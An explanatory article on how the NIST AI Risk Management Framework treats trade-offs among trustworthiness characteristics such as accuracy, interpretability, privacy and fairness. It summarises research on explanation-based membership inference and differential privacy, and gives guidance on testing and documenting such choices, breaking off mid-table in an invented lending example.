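# Trade-offs among trustworthiness characteristics in the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

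## What the NIST framework says about trade-offs

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US Department of Commerce agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023 to help organisations that design, build, buy or use AI systems manage the risks. NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system in the framework, including safety, privacy and fairness, and warns that they can conflict. A trade-off occurs when improving a system on one characteristic makes it worse on another.

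Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The relevant provision, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, gave NIST two years from 1 January 2021 to work on a voluntary framework with definitions of trustworthiness that apply across all sectors. Congress listed a dozen aspects to define, including explainability, privacy, bias and ethics. It did not ask NIST to rank them or to settle what should happen when they conflict.

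NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) covers any sector and any use. Although the framework is voluntary, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) notes that several US agencies refer to it, and that Colorado's original AI Act recognised it as a basis for a legal defence, before the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. NIST is revising the framework, but version 1.0 is still the published text. The same document has to serve both a hospital and a video-streaming company, which helps explain why NIST does not try to specify how much accuracy to give up for a privacy safeguard.

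### Seven characteristics and four functions

In short form, NIST describes the seven characteristics like this:

- Valid and reliable: objective evidence shows that the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and it performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions.
- Safe: under defined conditions, the system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment.
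- Secure and resilient: the system keeps out unauthorised users, withstands unexpected events and, if it has to degrade, does so safely.
- Accountable and transparent: people who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, and can hold someone responsible for the outcome. (NIST defines transparency but gives no definition of accountability.)
- Explainable and interpretable: explainability concerns how the system reached its output, interpretability what that output means to the person using it.
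- Privacy-enhanced: the design protects people's autonomy, identity and dignity, through values such as anonymity, confidentiality and control.
- Fair with harmful bias managed: the organisation deals with harmful bias and discrimination. Balanced predictions across groups are not enough, since people with disabilities may still be unable to use the system.

NIST draws the seven characteristics as a diagram of boxes. "Valid and reliable" is the base because NIST regards it as a necessary condition of trustworthiness, so a system that fails at its job is not trustworthy, however private or fair it is. "Accountable and transparent" is a tall box beside the others because it relates to all of them. NIST observes that a transparent system can still be inaccurate or unfair, but that it is hard to tell whether an opaque one is.

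A few months before the final version, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), described the seven characteristics as interrelated, with none elevated above the rest. That description no longer fits the final caption, which makes one of them a necessary condition.

Part 2 of the framework organises the work into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets policies, assigns responsibility and builds a culture in which people take risk seriously. Under Map, it works out what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. Under Measure, it tests and tracks the system against the trustworthiness characteristics. Under Manage, it decides which risks to treat first and how to treat them. Govern applies across the other three, and NIST expects organisations to return to all four over the life of a system.

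NIST divides these functions into 72 outcomes, which it calls subcategories. None of them mentions trade-offs, so an organisation could meet the wording of all 72 without ever recording that it gave up some accuracy for privacy. NIST discusses trade-offs in the explanatory text, mostly in section 3 of Part 1.

### The tensions that NIST names

NIST discusses trade-offs in less than a page of section 3. It begins by warning that addressing the characteristics one at a time will not ensure that a system is trustworthy. It says that trade-offs "are usually involved", that the seven characteristics rarely all apply, and that their importance varies with the situation.

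The "usually" in the final framework is weaker than the "always" in NIST's *AI RMF 2nd Draft* (2022), but the corresponding section of the draft named no particular conflict. Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) listed the explicit acknowledgement of tensions among the notable changes in the final version. The draft had already acknowledged trade-offs in general, so the new part was the examples. Section 3 proper gives three, and its later subsections add two more.

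| Tension | Where | NIST's qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and privacy | Section 3 | "in certain scenarios" |
| Predictive accuracy and interpretability | Section 3 | organisations "might face" it |
| Privacy-enhancing techniques and accuracy | Sections 3 and 3.6 | "under certain conditions such as data sparsity" |
| Accuracy and robustness | Section 3.1 | they "can be in tension" |
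| Privacy and security, bias or transparency | Section 3.6 | no condition or example |

NIST does not explain how interpretability and privacy come into conflict, but an explanation could plausibly reveal private information. For example, if a lender's system justifies a refusal by pointing to similar past applicants, it reveals information about them. The explanation may also help an attacker carry out membership inference, which means working out whether a given person's record was in a model's training data.

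The best-known conflict is between accuracy and interpretability. A model with thousands of interacting parts may predict better than a short list of rules but be too complex for anyone to follow how it reached its answer. NIST says an organisation might face this trade-off, but does not suggest that every accurate model is opaque.

The third example concerns privacy-enhancing techniques, which limit what a system reveals about the people in its data. A leading one is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a result. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the limit, and a smaller epsilon protects more. Designers usually meet the limit by adding random noise, which distorts results more when data are sparse. For an average over n records, each with a value between 0 and 1, a standard method adds noise with a typical size of 1/(εn). At ε = 0.1, the typical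 noise is 0.05 for 200 records, enough to blur a real difference between two groups of patients, and 0.00001 for a million records, which hardly anyone would notice.

The tension between accuracy and robustness is slightly odd because NIST places both within one characteristic, "valid and reliable". Robustness means that a system maintains its performance in a variety of circumstances, including ones its designers did not expect. NIST called the two "interdependent" in the 2022 draft but describes them as in tension in the final text. It made a similar change to the sentence on privacy. In the draft, privacy risks might "overlap" with security, bias and transparency, while in the final version they come with trade-offs.

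In a 2025 presentation that reproduces the seven characteristics, Vassilev, also at NIST, wrote more bluntly than the framework that it is impossible to maximise all of them at once. The presentation gives the trade-offs between adversarial robustness and accuracy and between adversarial robustness and explainability as examples. Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs that an attacker has designed to fool the system, so it is narrower than the robustness of section 3.1 and closer to security. Section 3 does not mention its trade-off with explainability.

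Accuracy appears in three of the five rows of the table, even though it belongs to the characteristic that NIST calls a necessary condition. This is consistent if "necessary" means that the system must be accurate enough for its intended use, because an organisation can then give up some accuracy above that minimum. NIST's definition of validity supports this reading, since it ties the requirements to a specific use rather than to the highest score available.

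Transparency can also conflict with interests that are not among the seven trustworthiness characteristics. NIST tells organisations that want to be more transparent to consider the resources this takes and their need to protect proprietary information. Commercial secrecy may be a legitimate interest, but a company that withholds information for that reason should not describe the choice as a trade-off between two trustworthiness characteristics.

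The qualifications in the table matter to anyone judging another organisation's choice, because NIST does not assert that any given system has any of these conflicts. A company that cites section 3 to defend weak privacy protection has shown only that such a conflict can occur, and it still has to show that its own system has one.

### Accuracy against fairness

In Section 3's example about privacy, NIST writes that when privacy-enhancing techniques reduce accuracy, the loss can end up "affecting decisions about fairness and other values in certain domains". NIST does not say whether fairness improves or worsens as a result, and Section 3 does not name accuracy and fairness as a conflicting pair.

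People who speak of a trade-off between accuracy and fairness mean that making a system treat groups more equally makes it less accurate, or that tuning it for accuracy makes it less fair. They usually measure fairness with a metric that compares how the system treats groups, such as the difference in their error rates. NIST has made a claim of this kind outside the framework. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations* describes a March 2025 NIST report on attacks against machine learning, which states that systems optimised for accuracy tend to do worse on adversarial robustness and fairness.

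The difference affects what an organisation should do. Suppose a bank adds noise to protect its customers' records, and its model then makes more mistakes about a small ethnic minority, for which it has few records. Accuracy and fairness have both fallen, and more data on that minority or a looser privacy limit could improve both. Suppose instead that the bank closes a gap in error rates between two groups by accepting more errors overall. It has given up some accuracy to gain fairness, and restoring the accuracy would reopen the gap.

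NIST introduces its three cases as examples, so an organisation can also treat the relationship between accuracy and fairness as a trade-off under the framework. It should support that claim with tests of its own system, and should not cite section 3 as if NIST had named the pair.

### What analysis can settle, and what it cannot

Most of NIST's guidance is in two statements that follow the examples. The first is that analyses can show "the existence and extent of tradeoffs between different measures" but not how to navigate them. The second is that how to navigate them depends on the values at play in the context, and that organisations should decide in a way that is "both transparent and appropriately justifiable".

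A hospital might have a model that flags patients at risk of sepsis. If it tests a stricter epsilon to better protect patients' records, it might find that the share of sepsis cases the model catches drops from 90 to 86 per cent. The hospital would then know that the trade-off exists and how large it is at that setting. A more precise test would not help it decide whether the added protection justifies missing four more sepsis cases in every hundred. Patients, doctors and the hospital's lawyers could all accept the figures and still disagree about that decision.

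Measuring and valuing are harder to separate than this suggests, as NIST partly admits. It describes the trade-off as one between "measures", and earlier in section 3 it calls for human judgement in choosing metrics and their thresholds. If the hospital had counted false alarms instead of missed cases, it might have found a smaller trade-off, or none. Someone chose to count missed cases, so an outsider who reviews the decision has to look at that choice as well as the final balance.

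NIST also discusses trade-offs in its description of the Measure function, where it says that measurement gives "a traceable basis to inform management decisions" when characteristics conflict. People still have to make those decisions, and the options NIST lists range from recalibrating the system to withdrawing it.

It is much less clear what counts as "appropriately justifiable", because NIST does not say to whom the organisation must justify its choice, or by what standard. It comes nearest in a boxed passage in the same section, where it says that a broad set of interested parties should inform any decision to deploy. NIST also warns that a developer and a deployer may see the same characteristic differently, so a justification that satisfies one may not satisfy the other. NIST's *AI RMF Roadmap* (2023) lists guidance on trade-offs as work still to be done.

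NIST's account of transparency covers design decisions, and how, when and by whom deployment decisions were made. An organisation that hides how it settled a trade-off therefore does badly on one of the seven characteristics, whatever it decided about the others. This gives the tall box in the diagram a practical consequence: an organisation may have reasons to disclose less about a model, but it must disclose that choice to follow the guidance.

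### Only as strong as the weakest?

NIST writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". This seems to be in tension with the rest of the passage, because NIST writes in the preceding sentence that some characteristics matter less in a given situation and that some may not apply at all.

Taken literally, the two statements imply different formulas for overall trustworthiness. Suppose a system has a score for each of the seven characteristics, c₁ to c₇. If trustworthiness is only as strong as the weakest characteristic, it equals min(c₁, …, c₇), and a poor score on any characteristic lowers it, however little that characteristic matters. If importance varies, the natural formula is a sum weighted by importance, w₁c₁ + … + w₇c₇, in which a high score on one characteristic can make up for a low score on another, such as high fairness for poor security.

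The drafting history probably explains the mismatch. In the 2022 draft, NIST described trustworthiness as "greater than the sum of its parts", next to a remark that the importance of each characteristic varies. NIST later dropped that description and added the weakest-link sentence, but kept the remark about importance.

The statements can still be reconciled. Context determines which characteristics apply and what level each must reach, and the weakest-link rule then applies to those characteristics, each judged against its own required level. A model that compresses video may need almost no interpretability, so a low score does no harm. A model that helps decide on loans needs a good deal of interpretability, and excellent security will not make up for a lack of it. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025), a paper on scoring AI systems for trustworthiness, similarly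 distinguishes the effect of context on people's preferences among characteristics from the hard constraints that context can impose.

This reading fits the boxed passage, where NIST describes three kinds of system as undesirable: highly secure but unfair ones, accurate but opaque ones, and inaccurate ones that are secure, private and transparent. Each does well on some characteristics but falls short on another that it needs. Under this reading, an organisation may trade one characteristic for another only if both stay at or above their required levels. If it cannot meet all the required levels, it has to change the system or consider whether to use AI for the task at all. NIST makes that last question the joint responsibility of everyone involved in building and running the system.

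The weakness here is that organisations largely set the levels themselves. An organisation that finds interpretability expensive can declare it unimportant for the case at hand, and the weakest-link rule then no longer applies to interpretability. NIST lets each organisation decide its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is prepared to accept in pursuit of its aims, except where laws or sector standards already set limits.

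## Testing whether a trade-off exists and how large it is

Published experiments show what to look for when testing for a trade-off and how a test can mislead, but they cannot establish whether a particular system has a trade-off or how large it is.

Even the direction of the effect between two characteristics needs checking. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) catalogues ten interactions between privacy, accuracy, fairness and similar aims, and several are not simple conflicts. For example, training a model to resist adversarial inputs may raise accuracy when there is little training data and is likely to lower it when there is plenty. With little data, a model tends to overfit, learning quirks of the training records instead of the general pattern, and the extra training discourages this.

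### Interpretability and privacy

A classifier divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each answer, and the border between two regions is called a decision boundary. Training tends to push the boundary away from the training records. Small changes to a record far from the boundary rarely alter the answer, so an explanation that lists the influence of each feature will show small values for that record and larger values for one near the boundary. Anyone who sees the explanation can therefore estimate the record's distance from the boundary and use it to guess whether the record was in the training data.

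Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, were the first to study at length whether explanations expose training data. Their attack guessed that a record came from the training data if its feature influences varied by less than a set threshold. Half of the test records came from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The attack did better than random guessing on shopping records with 600 features and on hospital stays with 6,170. It failed on images and on two datasets with far fewer features. On one of the two, a set of census records, the models were 85 per cent accurate on both training records and new ones, so they had memorised little that an attacker could detect.

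The attack also failed against LIME, a popular explanation method that varies the input many times and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. Shokri and colleagues conjectured that methods of this kind were not vulnerable.

*XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) has since disproved that conjecture by using LIME's own linear model to estimate the distance to the boundary. The attack needs about 30 records whose membership is known to set its threshold, then one query per target. It was right for 85 per cent of the shopping records, 71 per cent of a set of location records and 64 per cent of the hospital stays. Counterfactual explanations, which show a similar case that would have received a different answer, leaked more on the shopping data, where attacks were right up to 95 per cent of the time. On the census data, though, attacks on all three counterfactual methods stayed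 within one percentage point of chance. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), whose authors also worked on *XposedMIA*, reviewed 25 studies of such attacks and concluded that no type of explanation is uniformly unsafe.

These success rates can overstate the privacy lost through explanations, because an overfitted model leaks information about who was in its training data even without them. An attacker who knows the correct answer for a record can guess "member" if the model gets it right and "non-member" otherwise. With equal numbers of members and non-members, this succeeds at a rate of (training accuracy + 1 − test accuracy) / 2. The hospital-stay models of Shokri and colleagues were 98 per cent accurate on training records and 52 per cent on new ones, so the attack would succeed 73 per cent of the time.

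Oksuz and colleagues define the leakage from an explanation as how much better the same attack performs with the explanation than without it. In an experiment on brain recordings that they cite, counterfactual explanations raised an attack's accuracy from 58 to 77 per cent, a leakage of 19 percentage points.

Explanations that cite training records can reveal directly whose data the model was trained on. Shokri and colleagues tested a method that explains a prediction by showing the training records that influenced it most. When the method showed five records per prediction, 63 per cent of the records in a hospital dataset appeared in the explanation of their own prediction. The figure was 100 per cent for children up to the age of ten, who made up 0.2 per cent of the data.

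Defences have also improved. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tested 15 explanation methods on three image datasets. They measured leakage as the share of training records an attacker can identify while wrongly flagging only one in a thousand records that were not in the training data. They cut leakage by 46.5 to 95 per cent, either by retuning the methods or by capping extreme influence values, deleting weak ones and adding noise. They reported an average loss of explanation utility of at most 3.3 per cent.

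That small loss depends on what they counted as utility. They used stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, after a measure of faithfulness to the model gave erratic values. Added noise can improve the stability score, as they acknowledge, even if it makes the explanation less informative. For someone deciding whether to appeal against a decision, the loss of utility might be much more than 3.3 per cent.

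### Accuracy and interpretability

A model that people can follow must have a restricted form, such as a short list of rules or a sum of separate effects. If the real pattern does not fit that form, the model misses part of it. Many people infer from this that the most accurate model will always be opaque.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Her claim is mainly about tabular data with meaningful columns. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest equally well. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and if staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least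 one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

COMPAS could be a poor opaque model, so matching its performance proves little by itself. Rudin's stronger evidence is that standard machine-learning methods did not clearly beat interpretable ones at predicting rearrest either. In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, she found that the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Her team improved performance more by interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again. A comparison on a fixed dataset does not measure that benefit of interpretability.

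Recent work supports much of her case on tabular data, but the choice of interpretable model matters a lot. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces an interpretable neural network and compares it with older methods on seven datasets. The table gives macro F1, an accuracy score that weights every class equally and has a maximum of 1. XGBoost, the opaque model in the comparison, adds together the outputs of many small decision trees.

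| Dataset | XGBoost | Logistic regression | Decision tree | *XNNTab* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD | 0.815 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 |
| CH | 0.750 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.752 |
| CR | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 |
| SB | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 |
| CO | 0.942 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| GE | 0.638 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 |
| CA | 0.974 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 |

An organisation that tried only logistic regression, the simplest model in the table, would find a very large trade-off on the last three datasets. With the best interpretable model for each dataset, the gap is 0.02 or less on six of the seven and 0.064 on the other. The new network's scores come from its own developers and don't show whether a loan officer could follow it.

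Broader comparisons give similar results. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues tested an additive model, which sums separate effects of single features and small combinations of them, in *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026). It ranked in the top third against 29 other methods for predicting numbers and 32 for predicting categories. They also report that the additive structure helped when new data differed from the training data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets. Explainable boosting machines, a kind of additive model, were among the best for predicting numbers, but no stable ranking emerged for predicting categories, so an organisation doing the latter has to try several methods.

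Rudin's argument is weakest for images and language. She concedes that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks developers can build some interpretability into such models without losing accuracy. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says that deep networks generally perform best where data are plentiful, while additive models remain competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets. Nobody has a short list of rules that can translate a contract or hold a conversation, so the trade-off for those tasks is very large.

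Developers sometimes try to avoid choosing between accuracy and interpretability by keeping the opaque model and fitting a simpler one to explain it. This preserves accuracy, but the explanation may be wrong. Rudin points out that an explanatory model that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time is wrong about it the other 10 per cent. An organisation that does this has accepted less reliable explanations and should measure how often they are wrong.

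### Privacy and accuracy

Differentially private training changes how a model learns from each record. In ordinary training, the computer works out for each record how to adjust the model to reduce its error there, then applies the average adjustment to the model. The private version adds two steps:

1. It shrinks any adjustment larger than a fixed size C. An adjustment g becomes g × min(1, C/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is its size.
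2. It adds up the adjustments and then adds random noise in proportion to C, so that nobody can tell whether a particular record contributed.

Both steps can reduce accuracy, and they tend to hurt small groups most. A model usually makes more mistakes on people it has rarely seen, so their records produce large adjustments, which the first step shrinks. The noise also stays the same size however small the group is. Suppose a batch has 990 records from a majority and 10 from a minority, and the noise in any one direction is typically 5C. Each record can pull the model by at most C, so the majority can pull it by up to 990C, and the noise hardly affects what the model learns about them. The minority can pull it by at most 10C, which is only twice the typical noise.

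Sanderson and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that the overall loss of accuracy from differential privacy is typically minor but can be considerably greater for under-represented groups. They cite a 2019 paper by Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, "Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy", for the unequal loss. They also cite work showing that specially constructed models can stay approximately fair under differential privacy, so the harm to small groups is not inevitable.

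More recent figures come from Ben Hmida and colleagues, who compared their own defence with private training. Private training reduced model performance by 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, at an epsilon of 8. The reduction was 8 per cent on a version with 100 classes, at an epsilon of 10, and 2.5 per cent on traffic signs, at an epsilon of 9. They tried only one epsilon per dataset and did not break down the loss by class, so their results do not show how fast accuracy falls as protection increases or which classes lose the most.

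An epsilon of 8 also guarantees less than it may seem to. If an attacker wrongly labels a fraction f of non-members as members, differential privacy limits the share of members the attacker can catch to e^ε × f, plus a tiny allowance. For f = 0.001, the limit is about 0.27 per cent at ε = 1, but at ε = 8 the formula gives 298 per cent, so it sets no limit. In practice, private training on the ten-class photographs cut the share caught through one explanation method, SmoothGrad, from 10.38 to 0.19 per cent, but through another, Anchors, only from 45.44 to 41.79 per cent. An organisation that gives up a tenth of its model's performance should therefore attack its own model, as well as report epsilon, to check what protection it has received.

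Oksuz and colleagues note that the privacy guarantee of private training also covers any explanation computed only from the private model. It does not cover the details that a new customer submits, which an attacker may be able to reconstruct from a leaked explanation. *Explanations Leak* (2026) warns that the noise added in private training may make explanations less useful as well as predictions less accurate, so a test of private training on a system that explains its decisions has to measure privacy, accuracy and the usefulness of the explanations.

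### Accuracy and fairness

A developer usually makes a model fairer by adding a constraint, such as a maximum difference between two groups' error rates. The constraint rules out some models the developer could otherwise have chosen. The best remaining model cannot be more accurate than the best of the full set, at least on the data used to choose it, and it will often be less accurate.

Suppose a tool checks photographs of skin for disease. Of 1,000 patients, 900 have light skin and 100 have dark skin. The tool is wrong for 10 per cent of the light-skinned patients and 30 per cent of the dark-skinned ones, which makes 120 errors and an accuracy of 88 per cent. The developers give more weight to dark skin in training until both error rates are 14 per cent. There are now 140 errors, so closing the 20-point gap between the groups' error rates has lowered accuracy by two percentage points.

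If the developers instead collect more photographs of dark skin, and the error rate on dark skin falls to 10 per cent, the tool makes 100 errors. The gap closes and accuracy rises to 90 per cent. Developers therefore face the two-point loss of accuracy only if they cannot get better data.

Sanderson and colleagues are more pessimistic, summarising the literature as showing that fairness provisions, under every definition, never improve accuracy and typically reduce it. "Never" is plausible for a constraint added to a fixed dataset, but too strong if fairness provisions include better data or corrected labels. One of the definitions they list treats the model with the lowest error rates for the most people as the fairest, which makes fairness almost the same as accuracy. Whether a trade-off exists can therefore depend on the fairness metric.

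They don't give a typical size for the loss, which is the figure an organisation most needs. In 2021, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani found only small losses in public-policy tasks. Their finding is a good reason to distrust anyone who assumes a large loss without measuring it, but it is not evidence that the loss will be small for a different task.

More data will not always solve the problem. Sanderson and colleagues note that accuracy can differ between groups even when each has a similar number of training records. They also describe medical developers who may have to restrict a system to one ethnic group because they lack good data on others. Reported accuracy then stays high and no gap appears in the results, so a fairness test should also count the people left out, who get no benefit from the system.

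### What a sound test needs

A trade-off can look large because the developers put more effort into one of the options, so both sides of the comparison need tuning. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), a good guide to the design, compares interpretable models with tuned boosted trees on 40 tasks. It uses nested cross-validation, which means choosing each model's settings on one part of the data and scoring it on another. Sixteen of the tasks are artificial and require a model to combine features, which is where simple models are most likely to fail. For a privacy attack that uses explanations, the equivalent baseline is the same attack without the explanation.

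The test should also cover several settings of each method. Suppose the hospital whose sepsis model dropped from 90 to 86 per cent had tightened epsilon from 8 to 1. If it also tried 4 and 2, it might find that the model still catches 89 per cent of cases at 2, and that most of the loss comes from going from 2 to 1. An organisation faces a trade-off only once it has run out of changes that improve one characteristic without harming the other, and testing more settings may reveal such changes. Ben Hmida and colleagues found that for LIME and two other explanation methods, some settings leaked less than the defaults with almost no loss of stability.

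Measuring results by group requires enough patients in each group. If the hospital tests both versions on separate samples of 500 sepsis patients, the standard error of the difference in detection rates is about two percentage points, so a four-point drop is barely distinguishable from chance. For a minority group with 50 patients in each sample, the standard error is about 6.5 points, so the test could easily miss a serious harm. The hospital should then report the uncertainty and collect more cases rather than conclude that the groups fare equally.

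NIST's Playbook suggests actions for each outcome in the framework, and its *Measure* section supports several of these steps. *Measure* advises organisations to define acceptable limits for performance, evaluate results separately by characteristics such as race, age and disability, check whether measurements from one setting hold in another, and record the metrics they considered but did not use. The record of unused metrics is especially useful to an outside reviewer, because a team could make a trade-off look small by trying five measures of explanation quality and reporting only the one that barely changed.

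## Choosing between characteristics and recording the choice

An organisation still has to decide what to do about a trade-off after measuring it, but it should set some of the criteria for that decision, such as the accuracy it requires, before it sees the results. Otherwise, it can set the requirement at whatever level its favourite model reaches.

The Playbook has advice on trade-offs under all four functions, but NIST does not intend it as a checklist or a set of steps. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), an organisation with a governance structure can carry out the functions in any order. The order below suits a trade-off because each step relies on the ones before it.

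| Step | What the organisation settles | Relevant outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who decides, and who can challenge the decision | Govern 2.1, 2.3 and 4.1 |
| 2 | The purpose, the people affected, the alternatives and the most risk it will accept | Map 1.1, 1.5 and 1.6 |
| 3 | The metrics, their limits and what it will not measure | Measure 1.1 and 2.11 |
| 4 | Whether to go ahead, and with which version | Manage 1.1 and 2.1 |
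| 5 | The written reason for the choice | Map 1.5 and Manage 4.2 |

### Who decides

According to NIST's *Govern*, senior leaders should declare how much risk the organisation will tolerate and delegate the authority to manage it. They don't have to choose between two models themselves, but the choice should not fall to the team that built one of them. NIST suggests that developers and testers have separate management, and notes that testers in some organisations report directly to executives. These arrangements make it harder for a team to defend a model just because of the time it has already spent on it.

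A small company may not have enough staff for separate teams. NIST offers "effective challenge" as an alternative, in which experts question important design decisions and have the authority to change them. A privacy officer who can comment on a launch but cannot delay it doesn't meet that description.

The organisation also needs a policy on the possible verdicts, which NIST lists as approval, conditional approval and disapproval. Conditional approval is especially useful for trade-offs, since a model may be acceptable only if it passes another test or if staff review some of its decisions.

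### Context and consultation

NIST's *Map* recommends writing down the system's task, its benefits and its minimum functionality, since only performance above that minimum can be given up for another characteristic. The organisation should also identify the level of risk above which it will not deploy the system, or will withdraw it. If the risks are too difficult to map, NIST says the organisation may consider not going ahead.

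The alternatives should include doing without AI. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the US advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), highlights the advice to prefer a non-AI solution when it is more trustworthy. A narrower system may also help. NIST gives the example of a chatbot that follows a fixed path with template answers. Its risks are easier to measure and manage than those of an open-ended chatbot.

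NIST advises organisations to involve the people a system may affect when setting priorities and definitions, well before the design is finished. Involving them this early can change what the organisation measures. A bank's engineers might assume that refused applicants want to see the weight of every factor, when most would rather know one thing they could change before applying again. That is a different requirement, and meeting it may reveal much less about the model.

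NIST also warns of "participation washing", where consultation is only for show, and suggests that organisations be open about why they are consulting people. In NIST's *Map*, the decision to proceed can take feedback into account but stays independent of the vested financial or reputational interests of those consulted, so being consulted does not give anyone a veto. This applies to people inside the organisation, such as a sales director with a launch target, as well as to outside suppliers.

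Some of this advice may change. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST will update the Playbook after revising the framework, so an organisation should note which version it followed.

### Metrics and limits

For each metric, the organisation needs a limit and a planned response if the system goes beyond it. In the *Measure* part of the Playbook, NIST also recommends deciding how much performance may acceptably differ between groups, and looking for clusters of failures that don't show up in an average.

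NIST tells organisations to document any characteristic they will not measure, and to justify leaving it out. This matters because organisations tend to sacrifice unmeasured characteristics whenever there is a trade-off. If a lender checks accuracy every day but never checks whether applicants understand its explanations, a change that improves accuracy and makes the explanations worse will look like a pure gain. NIST suggests testing explanations on several audiences, including the people the system makes decisions about.

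The law may already set some of the limits. If it requires a lender to give specific reasons for a refusal, the lender cannot give them up to gain accuracy. The law can also restrict the remedies. NIST points out that some methods for reducing bias use demographic information, which could conflict with legal bans on intentional discrimination. A lawyer should review the options before the organisation pays to test them.

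In August 2026, NIST published a draft that covers test design in more detail. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (American National Standards Institute, 2026) describes the draft as a four-stage method for building tests around an organisation's own objectives.

### Defining "fair" before testing

Fairness needs particular care because reasonable definitions of it can be incompatible. NIST lists several fairness metrics in *Measure* and cites Alexandra Chouldechova's 2017 paper "Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact", which describes one such conflict.

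Suppose a model flags loan applicants who it predicts will default. In any group, four quantities are related:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

- p is the default rate, the share of the group who would default.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged applicants who would default.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of defaulters whom the model flags.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who would repay but whom the model flags anyway.

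The formula comes from counting people. In a group of N applicants, the model correctly flags p × TPR × N applicants. For each correct flag, it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones on average. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N people who would repay gives the false positive rate.

Two groups of 3,000 applicants might have default rates of 20 per cent and 33.3 per cent, and a model might have a PPV and TPR of 0.8 in both. In the first group, the model flags 480 of the 600 defaulters and 120 of the 2,400 people who would repay, a false positive rate of 5 per cent. In the second, it flags 800 of the 1,000 defaulters and 200 of the 2,000 people who would repay, a false positive rate of 10 per cent. Someone who would repay is twice as likely to be wrongly refused in the second group, even though a flag is equally reliable in both.

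The lender could bring the second group's false positive rate down to 5 per cent only by changing TPR or PPV. If PPV stays at 0.8, TPR has to fall to 0.4, so the model would miss 600 of the 1,000 defaulters instead of 200. With better data on the second group, the lender could keep TPR at 0.8, but PPV would rise to about 0.89, so a flag would be more likely to be correct in the second group than in the first. As long as default rates differ and the model wrongly flags some people, it cannot equalise all three measures at any useful level of detection.

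The choice of which measure to equalize depends on values. A creditworthy applicant who is refused has good reason to care about the false positive rate, while a lender may want a flag to mean the same risk whoever the applicant is. The default rates may themselves reflect past unfairness, for example if one group has had to pay higher interest. If a lender chooses its definition of fairness after the test, it can cite PPV to call the model fair even when a critic could call it unfair based on the false positive rate.

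### The options once a conflict appears

The first decision in NIST's *Manage* function is whether the system achieves its purpose and should proceed. This comes before any choice between versions, since the best of three models may still be worse than the process it would replace. NIST gives the trade-off between performance and transparency as an example of one that may need regular reassessment, so the decision may have to be revisited after launch.

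If measurement shows a conflict, NIST lists these options:

- Recalibration: adjusting the system, for example by loosening epsilon or moving the score at which a lender refuses a loan.
- Impact mitigation: reducing the harm that results, for example by having a person review each refusal.
- Removal: taking the system out of design, development, production or use.
- Other controls: NIST names compensating, detective, deterrent, directive and recovery controls, but does not define them there.

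These control names are common in security and auditing. A compensating control replaces a safeguard that the organisation cannot use, such as a cap on queries where differential privacy would reduce accuracy too much. Detective controls, such as monthly staff checks of error rates by group, find problems. Deterrent controls discourage misuse, directive controls tell people what to do, and recovery controls correct problems afterwards, for example by reopening wrongly refused applications. These controls are worth considering before giving up much of any characteristic, because they can reduce a harm without changing the model.

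NIST also sorts responses to risk into mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting. Transferring a risk needs caution here because insurance may cover a lender's costs after a privacy breach but does not keep the applicants' records private. NIST recommends documenting any remaining risks and disclosing them to the organisations that buy or use the system.

### An invented example: a lender with three models

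A lender tests three models on 10,000 past applicants, 8,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B. It gave loans to all of them, so it knows who repaid. Model 1 is opaque, Model 2 is Model 1 with differential privacy added, and Model 3 is interpretable. A prediction is right if it matches whether the applicant repaid.

| Model | Right in group A | Right in group B | Total errors | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
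| 1, opaque | 90% | 86% | 1,080 | 89.2% |
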